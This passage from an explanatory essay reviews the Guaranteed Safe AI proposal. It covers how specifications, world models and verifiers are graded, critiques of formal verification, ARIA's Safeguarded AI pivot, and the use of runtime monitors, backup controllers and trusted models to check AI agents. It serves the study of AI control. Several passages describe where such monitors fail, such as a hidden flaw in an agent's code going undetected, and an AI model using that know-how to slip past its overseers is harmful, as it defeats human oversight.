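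For driverless cars, they suggest a ranked set of formal rules, plus a smaller set that the backup system maintains when conditions fall outside the world model. For household robots, their example specification is a list of chores together with "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they give no formula for harm in a home. Writing one is difficult, and robot constitutions and semantic filters have only partly solved the problem.

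Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. They grade specifications from 0 to 7 and place a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets at level 2. A trusted model that reviews actions against written instructions would also be at level 2. They grade world models from 0 to 5 and place learned black-box simulators, such as the models behind the filters for spills, at level 1. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour the check has covered.

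People are especially hard to model, so the world model can contain a set of possible behaviours rather than a single prediction, and the verifier can require safety for all of them. Bajcsy and Fisac also take this approach, but they note that pessimistic assumptions about people have often made machines too cautious in ordinary encounters. Including everything a person could conceivably do will produce many false interventions, but if the set includes only likely behaviour, the guarantee won't cover the rest.

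Critics doubt that the guarantee would mean much outside a computer. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent.

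Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend that time identifying specific threats and analysing them directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both objections. The main reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to prove a system safe. The separation rule for humanoids is similar, since it assumes a top walking speed and doesn't predict where anyone is going. Critics had also objected that proofs would cover only short periods. The reply uses Black-Box Simplex to argue that short periods can be enough,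 because the verifier only has to show that a backup controller could still recover after the next few steps.

The reply is convincing for systems that scientists understand well, and it limits its claims to them. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because formally specifying safety for open-ended language seems intractable. This excludes much of what a trusted model would review, such as emails, research plans and advice. A runtime monitor that compares predictions with observations doesn't fill this gap, because it helps only if the two diverge before the harm is done. For example, a flaw in a program may cause no unexpected behaviour until an intruder exploits it.

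The proposal's main public funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed its plans. It has committed £59 million to the work, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon gain the necessary abilities anyway. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In May 2026, the programme's current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for verifying software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. It still hopes to certify control systems that combine a main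 controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

The new focus could help with hostile controllers, because the core of an operating system keeps the programs on a computer separate. Ammann reports that verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. A verified core could make it much harder for a hostile agent to reach its monitor, but it wouldn't help the monitor detect a flaw hidden in the agent's code.

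Developers still need a person or a trusted model to review for flaws like that. Zheng and colleagues, in their agenda for systems that use foundation models, recommend treating these models as assistants and independently checking their outputs wherever correctness can be formally specified. A company could apply this to a purchasing agent by having the bank enforce the spending limit and a trusted model judge whether each invoice looks genuine. The trusted model could block a payment within the limit but could not approve one above it.
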